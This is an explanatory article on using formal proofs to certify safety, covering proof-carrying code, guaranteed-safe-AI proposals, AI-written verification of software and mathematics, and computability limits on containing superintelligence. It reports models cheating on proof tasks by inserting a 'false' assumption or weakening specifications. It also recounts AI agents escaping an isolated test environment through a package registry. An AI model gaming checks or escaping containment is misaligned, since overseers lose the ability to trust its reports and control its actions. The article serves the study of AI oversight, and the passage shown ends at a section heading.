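# Could an AI prove safety guarantees that humans cannot, and what would such proofs cover?

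## What a safety proof is and why an untrusted AI could supply one

Formal verification means mathematically proving that a system behaves as its designers require. Most safety engineers run a system on many inputs, look for failures and repair what they find. Verification engineers instead write down exactly what the system must never do and prove that it never does it, on any input. Chip makers have used such methods for decades, and researchers have verified a compiler and the core of an operating system. Since about 2023, several AI researchers have proposed extending the practice to AI systems far more capable than the people who oversee them. Such a system would have to deliver a proof of safety along with whatever it designs or does, and its overseers would check the proof before letting anything run. The proposal depends on the fact that one can check a proof without trusting whoever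 produced it.

These proofs are more rigid than the ones in mathematics journals. A formal proof is a chain of steps, each following from stated axioms and definitions by fixed rules, in a notation that a program called the checker can check. People mostly write formal proofs in proof assistants, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A proof assistant's kernel is the small trusted core that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The prover is whoever or whatever searches for the proof. It has to establish that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what the system must always or never do.

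The specifications that matter most here are safety properties, which state that some defined bad event never happens, on any input and at any time. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, build their analysis on an asymmetry in such statements (the symbols in the title are logicians' labels for "for all" and "there exists"). One finite run of the system is enough to refute a false safety property, but no finite collection of runs is enough to establish a true one, because the property also covers the runs nobody tried. A system that has passed ten thousand tests could still fail on the next input, which an attacker gets to choose.

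### One small proof in full

Take a tank with a heater and a drain valve, and the requirement that the valve never opens while the pressure is high. In a simple model of the tank, the valve is open or closed, the heater is on or off, and the pressure is low or high, which makes eight possible states. The system starts with the valve closed, the heater off and the pressure low. After that it changes by one move at a time, and there are six kinds of move:

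1. The heater switches on, but only when the valve is closed.
2. The heater switches off, at any time.
3. The valve opens, but only when the heater is off and the pressure is low.
4. The valve closes, at any time.
5. The pressure rises from low to high, but only when the heater is on.
6. The pressure falls from high to low, at any time.

Moves 1 to 4 are the controller's program. Moves 5 and 6 are a small piece of physics and form a world model, the literature's term for a mathematical description of a system's surroundings and how the system's actions change them.

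The requirement needs to be stated carefully even here. Read literally, it follows from move 3 alone, and it would allow the pressure to build up while the valve is open, which presumably nobody wants. So we define the bad event as any state in which the valve is open and the pressure is high, however the system got there.

The six moves can follow one another in endlessly many orders, so there are infinitely many runs. To cover them all at once, the prover looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and survives every step, so that it holds forever. An obvious candidate is the absence of the bad event: "the valve is not open while the pressure is high." This fails. Consider the state with the valve open, the heater on and the pressure low. It satisfies the candidate, yet move 5 leads from it straight to the bad event. The real system never enters that state, but nothing in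 the candidate rules it out. A stronger condition does:

*If the valve is open, then the heater is off and the pressure is low.*

The proof follows the three steps that Kang and Kim describe as usual. First, the condition must hold in the initial state, and it does, because the valve starts closed. Second, every move must preserve the condition. Move 1 happens only when the valve is closed and leaves it closed. Move 3 happens only when the heater is off and the pressure is low, as the condition requires for an open valve. Move 4 closes the valve. Moves 2 and 6 switch the heater off or lower the pressure, and neither can break the condition. Move 5 raises the pressure, but it happens only when the heater is on, and the condition guarantees that the valve is then closed. Third, the condition must rule out the bad event, and it does, because it allows the valve to be open only when the pressure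 is low.

That is eight short checks: one for the start, six for the moves and one for the bad event. The condition holds at the start and each move preserves it, so it holds after any number of moves.

With eight states, one could also list the five that the system can reach. Listing states is infeasible for real machines, since a computer with *n* bits of memory has up to 2^*n* states. The invariant argument does not grow that way. If the pressure could be any real number and counted as high above some threshold, the eight checks would stay the same. Only finding the right condition took thought.

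### Why the prover needs no trust

The point about the valve applies to proofs in general. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes verification as a search through these strings for a proof, which is hard to find but trivial to check. Its example is the checker for Metamath, a very simple proof language. The checker takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

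Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to check by eye. It is a proof that four statements about two unknowns cannot all be true together: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". A solver might try every combination of truth values, of which there are four here and 2^*n* for *n* unknowns. The written proof has two steps, each with a hint naming the earlier statements to use.

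The first step derives x and includes a hint pointing to statements 1 and 2. If x were false, statement 1 would make y true, and statement 2 would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction from x and statements 3 and 4, since x makes y true by statement 3 and statement 4 then fails. The checker looks up the named statements in order and makes no choices, because the prover has already chosen the steps and the statements each one uses. Security analysts care about such proofs because "no attack path exists" often reduces to the claim that a set of statements cannot all be true, and without a proof they have nothing to inspect when a solver reports this.

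A proof's validity does not depend on its source. The prover may be a mathematician, a language model that guesses, or a hostile system trying to deceive its overseers. If the checker works, it will accept only valid proofs, and it will accept every valid proof it is given. Kang and Kim make this point about current AI systems, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a deductive program accepts or rejects each one. How the model produced a candidate does not affect whether an accepted one is correct. People also don't need to understand the proof or the system it is about. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) state this conclusion explicitly in a footnote to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, adding that people need to understand only the checker's code.

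Philipp's own project is a working example. AI agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code, and a human reviewed only the specifications. Philipp assumed that the agents might cheat, since other groups had already caught models suppressing a failed proof obligation by inserting an assumption, in one case "false", from which anything follows. An agent could also weaken the specification until it is trivial to satisfy. So the project freezes each specification after review, blocks the agents from editing it, and compares every unproved assumption in the code against a published list. Guarding against an untrusted prover therefore takes little work, but someone has to protect the specification as well as check the proof.

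### Proof-carrying code

The idea of shipping a proof together with a program dates from the 1990s. An operating system can work faster if applications may install small pieces of their own code in its innermost part, the kernel, but a faulty or malicious piece could corrupt the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addresses this risk with proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

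In one of their examples, an operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user process. Each entry has a tag and a data word. A process can read both parts of its own entry, but it can change only the data word, and only if the tag is not zero. It cannot access other entries. A user wants to install seven machine instructions that add one to the data word if the tag is not zero.

The recipient, here the operating system, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never makes a forbidden memory access. The policy also contains the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition that the recipient promises will hold when it calls the program (for instance, that a certain register holds the address of the caller's own entry).

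Next the producer writes the program and runs the published procedure on it, which produces a formula. For the seven instructions, the formula means that for any register and memory contents that satisfy the precondition, the tag and the data word are readable, and the data word is writable if the tag is not zero. The producer proves the formula and puts the code and proof in one file.

The recipient then extracts the code from the file, recomputes the formula from it, and checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. If it does, the code can run any number of times without further checks. Recomputing the formula protects the recipient from tampering, because altering the code in transit will almost always change the formula, and the old proof will no longer fit. If someone alters both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

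Necula and Lee tried this on four network packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which incoming data an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per proof when it didn't get stuck and need human help. The checker, about five pages of C, took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Checking was thousands of times faster than proving, for programs that were easy to prove safe. The filters also ran about ten times faster than the standard ones of the day, which an interpreter had to check at every step.

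Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, published a year later, acknowledged that proofs are hard to produce. Proving a program with loops safe requires an invariant for each loop, and finding invariants is in general very hard. Necula doubted that proving programs safe after the fact would scale to programs of realistic size, and put more hope in compilers that produce a proof as they translate. For most of the time since, proofs have been easy to check but hard to produce. Interest in proof-carrying code returned because an AI that is good at finding proofs could produce them. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the idea from programs to single actions. An AI agent submits an action with a cryptographic certificate that the action complies with a published policy, and the recipient can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

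### Two proposals for advanced AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, want powerful machines to be able to run only proof-carrying code. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms, as they do now, and then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. People control the specifications, with AI help, and the AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

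Software guarantees give little protection if someone can run other software, so Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also covers hardware. *Provably compliant hardware* would run only software that comes with a valid proof. *Provable contracts* are rules in secure hardware that check a formal condition before a physical device acts. A drone could not take off, and a DNA synthesiser could not start, without a proof that the action meets the rules. *Meta-contracts* govern how anyone may create or change the contracts, for example by a defined voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories and go on to the chips that run AI. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to build a virus, they want the design program, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drone each to require a proof that the group cannot supply.

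They also argue that this is the only path to control. They reason that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there is some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This inference holds for a machine with finitely many states, because a complete list of the reachable states would itself prove any safety property that is true. But a system may be secure even if nobody has found a proof, and a proof too long for any computer to store is no use to a defender.

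A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. It covers any approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee. The verifier can be a proof checker or anything else that provides assurance that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The framework does not restrict how developers build the AI, so a neural network that nobody understands can qualify if the verifier can establish that its outputs satisfy the specification.

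Guarantees in this framework come in very different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What supports the claim of safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: ad hoc, then standardised, then randomised from templates |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failure, from outside and then with a view of the system's internal states |
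| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero relative to the world model |
| 10 | The same as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. For formal proofs, they consider level 9 sufficient, even though level 10 sounds ideal, because people can rely on the checker without reading the proof.

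World models and specifications also range from weaker to stronger. A world model may be a black-box simulator trained on data, a causal model that human experts have audited, or a formally verified simplification of the laws of physics. A specification may be a handwritten rule about one narrow hazard, like the valve's, or even a complete encoding of everything people might want. The strength of the whole depends on all three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^*n* in the real world. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a flawless proof about a thousand steps supports a confidence of about 37 per cent. Reducing ε or covering fewer steps raises that figure quickly, but improving the proof does not.

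The approach has gained some official standing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. In Britain, the state research agency ARIA has funded a programme on it, which Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reported that AI had advanced faster than the original plan assumed, and that the programme had therefore moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. Ammann also thought it less likely than before that countries would agree in time to let powerful AI act only through verified gatekeepers. The programme's first target is now cybersecurity. It still divides the work as Necula did, with AI searching for proofs and a small trusted checker verifying them.

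### Four conditions on an accepted proof

Suppose an AI supplies a proof that a system is safe and the checker accepts it. Kang and Kim list four other conditions that must hold for the deployed system to be safe, and the proof establishes none of them.

The checker must be sound, meaning it accepts only valid proofs. A checker is a program and can have bugs, and a capable prover might find them before its overseers do.

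The theory used for the proof must be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. For safety properties, consistency is also enough. Suppose the theory proved the valve safe, but some run ended with the valve open at high pressure. That run is finite, so the theory could also prove, by following it step by step, that the bad event occurs. It would then prove a statement and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do. Mathematicians cannot prove the consistency of such a theory from within it, but many other proofs rest on the same assumption, and logicians have studied it for a century. It is probably the least worrying of the four conditions.

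The definitions must be adequate, so that the formal statement means what people mean by "safe". The valve's literal specification failed this requirement because it allowed the pressure to rise behind an open valve, and a prover would have satisfied it in one line.

Finally, the model must match the deployed system. Move 5 allows the pressure to rise only when the heater is on. If sunlight can also heat the tank, the tank is dangerous even though the proof is still valid. Kang and Kim give the example of the July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment through its package registry, a service for fetching software. The testers had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim note that a proof about the environment as the testers understood it would have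 been correct, and the agents would still have escaped.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. It is never empty. Philipp, who set out to trust no component by default, still lists as trusted Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and translators, the programs that read input files, and the human review of the specifications. He also does not consider attacks on hardware or the operating system.

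Whether an AI can find safety proofs and what those proofs cover are therefore separate questions. The first is whether a strong prover can produce invariants and proofs that people have failed to produce, for systems that people want to use. Computability theory rules out a method that works for every program, but it leaves open how many particular programs a good prover can handle, and existing results already partly answer that. The answer to the second question depends on the trusted base. An AI can help there too, by attacking a checker to expose its bugs, or by criticising a draft specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to. But skill at proving does not help with the fourth condition, because a prover that has only the six moves to work from cannot learn from them that the sun shines on the tank.

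## What AI provers have found that people had not

People fail to find proofs for quite different reasons, and an AI that overcomes one of them may still be stuck on another.

People often know how to write a proof, but the labour costs too much. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers verified in Isabelle. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The work needed rare skill, but a second team with the same budget could presumably verify a similar system.

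Other proofs are too long or intricate for people to carry out by hand, even though every step is routine. One example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of cases, which a computer then worked through. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this was the first major theorem whose proof relied on computer calculation, and Georges Gonthier's formal version of 2005 takes about 60,000 lines of Rocq.

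A proof may also depend on an idea that nobody has had. Hiring more people doesn't predictably help, because nobody can tell them what to do. The tank's invariant was a small example, since no amount of extra checking would have produced it. Finding the missing invariant for a large program might require serious mathematics.

These reasons overlap. People could complete some very long proofs with enough money, and a problem can stay open because few people tried it. Still, for any AI result, one can ask whether people would have needed a bigger budget, a machine for the routine steps, or a new idea to get it themselves.

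### Automating the labour

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected AI to change the economics of formal verification. He argued that language models are unusually well suited to writing proof scripts, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. He also expected demand to rise, since people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code themselves.

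In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Max Tegmark's group reported in 2025 that language models succeeded on 82 per cent of such tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Part of the difference comes from the tools, because Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the argument.

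Newer scores on related tests are higher. In an evaluation summarised by ScienceToStartup, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER, and 81.3 per cent also passed the benchmark's own automatic comparison. In *lf-lean*, a project of the verification company Theorem, models had to translate the 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and prove each translation faithful. They succeeded on 97 per cent. These tasks differ from the 2025 ones, so the percentages do not form a trend. A trained person can also do these problems, so the scores measure how far AI can replace expert labour and reveal little about whether it can produce new ideas.

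### The 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published a far larger trial in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Its targets were 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes an arbitrary string of bytes to the library.

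A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. Its author expects the program to exit normally on any input, and the fuzzer tries as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem turned that expectation into a formal statement and had Claude prove it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no fuzzer can test a noticeable fraction of them.

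The proofs are about compiled machine code, so a compiler bug cannot undermine them as it could a proof about source code. The team compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them against the formal statements. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points.

The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the proofs' total length. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30 per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

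Trying to prove that a faulty program never crashes is a good way to find the fault, because the proof fails where the program goes wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In some cases Claude patched the program and then proved the patched version safe, so the guarantee does not cover the copies people had already installed.

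Claude also proved a stronger statement about zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, which is that it conforms to the published standard for its data format. The guarantee for most of the libraries is much narrower, and a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies the specification. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget and a simplified model of Linux. Claude could not prove some of the targets, and Anthropic published their specifications as open problems.

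The largest practical limitation is that the theorem covers a build of each library that few people run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's own statement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor families in ordinary computers and phones. Most people also link the libraries to a different version of the C standard library, the basic routines that nearly every C program uses.

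The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This overstates the labour saved, since machine-written proofs can be very long-winded, and "does not crash" is a much weaker claim than the one the seL4 team proved, that the code does what its specification describes. But even a hundredth of that figure is 180 person-years, compared with a few weeks for the machine-written proof.

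That greatly changes what people can afford to verify, but it is not evidence that the AI used knowledge that verification experts lacked. A patient expert could have proved the same property for any one of the smaller programs, though nobody was going to pay for 239 such proofs.

### Software that people use

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 soon moved the method closer to real machines. They began work on x86 programs in mid-September 2026, combining AI models with expert guidance. Leip describes the result as the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of such a program under Linux with glibc, the system's usual C library.

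The added difficulty comes mostly from the amount of detail in the code. Before an ordinary C program starts its own work, glibc runs a start-up routine that executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the equivalent on RISC-V with the simpler library. When this routine compares two strings of text, the simpler library uses 14 instructions with 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it heavily for speed.

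Following 45 jumps requires no new mathematical concept, but people lose track. If any of the software proofs is too intricate to do by hand, as the proof of the four-colour theorem is, it is probably this kind. Zellic's theorem also has many conditions. It applies to one specific processor, assumes that nothing outside interferes with the program, and allows the program to crash during start-up.

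Google's AI laboratory DeepMind worked on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, which might matter to hundreds of millions of people. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the compiled code. People guided one agent in writing the specifications, and the prover agents then worked alone. The result depends on trusting about 26,000 lines, which consist of the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

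The properties go well beyond not crashing. They include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after an attacker has broken in. Cryptographers had analysed protocols like this on paper for years, but Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

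The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It covered a small test program for one-to-one conversations and left out key generation. To check whether the specifications could catch real bugs, the team put two historical bugs back into the code, and the agents proved that each one violated a security theorem.

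AI has also made it possible to attempt proofs about software that nobody had specified properly. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython into Lean function by function, test each translation on tens of thousands of inputs and then prove theorems about it. By November 2026 a second agent, acting as reviewer, had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16 per cent of the total. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. However, the theorems are about the Lean translations, and testing is the only evidence that these behave like the original code.

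Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that aims to provide machine code for every algorithm in a popular Python package, on six families of processor, with proofs that each piece computes the right function and that its running time does not leak secrets. Its approach comes from an existing library by Amazon Web Services. Its developers say language models made it possible to apply that approach to every algorithm and every processor.

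### Known proofs in a form a computer can check

Some of the most impressive AI results in mathematics in 2026 were formalizations. AI agents took a proof that people had already found and rewrote it in enough detail for a proof assistant to check.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after more than 350 years of attempts by others. Turning it into a formal proof was expected to take years more. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do it, and the plan for the first phase runs to 86 pages.

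In August 2026 a team of Claude agents finished formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic says the proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument and built on Mathlib and parts of Buzzard's project.

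How the agents' work was organised mattered a good deal. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating. The successful run used a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements, each linked to the ones it depended on, so that many agents could work on separate parts. Before any agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early.

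The agents also had to solve small problems where the published argument could not be carried directly into Lean. On the fifth day, one of them got stuck on a geometric step and found an algebraic way around it. That morning, the agents had allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. Even a formalization can therefore require some invention, but the most important ideas came from Wiles and other mathematicians decades earlier.

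The company Axiom Math followed in October 2026 with a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof that the list of these groups is complete is about 15,000 pages long.

This comes closer to exceeding what people can do. Mathematicians had written every part of the proof, but hardly anyone could claim to have checked all of it personally. Even stating the theorem formally takes a lot of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, notes that the file with Axiom Math's statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Checking that such a statement matches what mathematicians intend is a separate problem.

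### Results that nobody had before

AI has also helped people solve open problems in mathematics. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article by the software verification company Galois, lists three posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (numbers 728, 281 and 1196 in the usual catalogue).

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code. One presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. According to the Xena post, the Lean code for that paper covers only a corollary of the conjecture. The post adds that the code for about 38 of the papers does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A sign error forced the withdrawal of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

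A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. These points govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In its account of the Fermat project, Anthropic describes AI work on the Riemann hypothesis as novel mathematics and its own achievement in that project as verification.

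Some open problems may have been within people's reach. Erdős left hundreds of questions, and a specialist might have settled one of the neglected ones in a few weeks. It is hard to argue that the Riemann hypothesis only needed more work, because many of the best mathematicians of the last century and a half tried to prove it. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore the best evidence so far that AI can help find proofs that depend on ideas people did not have.

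There is some reason to think this ability would carry over to safety proofs. Finding an invariant is much like finding the right lemma in a mathematical proof, since in both cases the prover can try a candidate, see where it fails and strengthen it. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs this way, to test its own hypotheses when it works on new theorems.

On the other hand, a famous conjecture is a short, precise statement that experts have good reason to believe, whereas a large program's invariant may be a sprawling condition with no elegant reason behind it. The program may also be unsafe. The 123-library study is encouraging about finding sprawling invariants, since Claude found what it needed for many messy programs. But the specifications were simple, and the programs had already survived years of testing.

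### Guarantees that wait on open mathematics

Some safety guarantees could not be proved because they depended on unproved mathematics. The number theorist Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of n holding for every positive whole number n. An artificial example is a controller that tests this inequality for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and opens a valve if it ever finds a failure. The safety property "the valve never opens" is then true exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody could have certified that controller until November 2026, however much they spent on verification.

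Nobody would build such a controller, but proofs about real algorithms have also depended on unproven conjectures. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime. His proof that it is always right assumed a stronger, generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a different test and proved it both correct and reasonably fast without any such assumption.

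The stakes are highest in encryption. EconoTimes notes that the Signal proofs hold only under stated assumptions about the cryptographic building blocks. Proofs of this type usually show how any method of reading the messages could be used to quickly solve an underlying mathematical problem, such as recovering a secret number from the result of a calculation that is easy to do and apparently hard to undo. Attackers therefore cannot read the messages as long as nobody can solve that problem quickly.

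Nobody has proved that the problems underlying most encryption in use are hard to solve. Cryptographers believe they are because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. Verifying the code that implements a cipher does not prove that the underlying problem is hard. Verified Garbage comes with proofs that its machine code computes the standard ciphers correctly, and those proofs would remain valid even if someone broke one of the ciphers.

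An old method called the one-time pad needs no such assumption. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message, except perhaps its length, if the key is random, at least as long as the message, kept secret and used only once. The method is rarely practical, because the two parties must first share as much secret key as they will ever send in messages. Ordinary encryption uses short keys, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try them all, so its security depends on the assumption that there is no fast way to break it.

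The P versus NP question asks whether two classes of problems are the same. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Finding an encryption key is a typical NP problem, because a computer can quickly check a candidate key against known messages.

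If P equals NP, and the fast method for solving NP problems is fast in practice as well as in theory, then almost all encryption with short keys fails. But a proof that P differs from NP would not show that encryption is secure. It would establish that some problems in NP have hard instances, yet the particular problem behind a cipher could still turn out to be easy. Encryption also needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. *Quanta Magazine* reported in December 2026 that P versus NP was still open.

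A stronger prover might settle such questions in either direction. If it proved that a cipher's underlying problem is hard, the Signal theorem would need one fewer assumption and become a stronger guarantee. If it instead found a fast way to solve the problem, that method would be an attack that made the messages readable. The formal proof would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would be false.

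This also affects proposals for controlling advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware has to verify that instructions are genuine, and the cryptographic certificates proposed for agents' actions generally rest on hardness assumptions too. An AI good enough at mathematics to supply the safety proofs may also be good enough to undermine these assumptions. Overseers who rely on both the proofs and the assumptions would want to know about a broken assumption before the AI could exploit it.

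### Guarantees about AI systems

The programs in these studies are file readers, a messaging protocol, a programming language and cryptographic routines, and none is an AI system. The theorems that required new ideas are about numbers and algebra rather than the safety of any machine in use. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published safety guarantee for an AI system that people could not have found with more labour.

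An optimist can reply that this is mostly a matter of time. The 123-library study, the Signal proofs and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all appeared within about two months. Provers can now handle large amounts of proof work and, at least sometimes, find the ideas a proof needs, so the remaining step is to apply them to the right problems. For the ordinary software around an AI system, this is a good argument. The programs that isolate a model from the internet, check its permissions or keep its logs are conventional code, and people can state at least some of what that code must never do. People lacked the guarantees that were too expensive to obtain just as they lacked the ones nobody knew how to prove, and verifying this code is now affordable, which it was not in 2025.

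The argument is weaker for the model itself. In every success so far, the prover had a precise statement to work on. The fuzz tests implied one, Signal's designers had described the properties they wanted, and Riemann had written down a conjecture. For a neural network with billions of learned numbers, people can state some narrow properties and try to prove them, but nobody has formally defined what it would mean for the model to behave safely in general. Better provers remove the other obstacles first, so the lack of such a definition becomes more important.

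## Safety properties that no prover can establish in general

Even if people had a precise definition of safety for some system, computability theory, the study of which questions programs can answer, would limit what an ideal prover could prove. Logicians have known these limits since the 1930s, and over the past decade several researchers have applied them to AI. Some conclude that nobody can ever certify a superintelligent system as safe. The main theorems are correct, but that conclusion usually depends on how the researchers define safety, containment or general intelligence.

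### A program that solves a puzzle first

The basic limit comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, D, existed, someone could use it to write another program, G. G takes the text of any program and uses D to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. G then does the opposite, running forever if D's output is "stops" and stopping if D's output is "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of D's output about G, so D is wrong in that case.

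*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a result about harm. The same construction works for the tank if the forbidden act is opening the valve at high pressure. For any program and input, we can write a controller that first simulates the program on that input, with no outside effects, and then opens the valve at high pressure. The controller is unsafe if the simulated program stops and safe if it runs forever, because then the controller never gets to the valve. A procedure that correctly sorted all controllers into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same holds for any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have it or none do.

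The simulated program can search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is true. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps, enough to cover every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never performed the forbidden operation. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, performed the operation at step 1,001. The controller built on the Riemann hypothesis had the same form as the Goldbach program.

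A particular program may still have a safety proof. As Kang and Kim point out, undecidability only rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, so it doesn't affect the eight checks for the tank.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Their proof that containment is impossible depends on the second condition, which rules out any false alarms. An overseer who blocks every action prevents all the harm those actions would do, but makes the system useless. An overseer who allows only actions with an accepted proof of harmlessness also prevents that harm, and may still allow many actions.

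### Searching with a better prover

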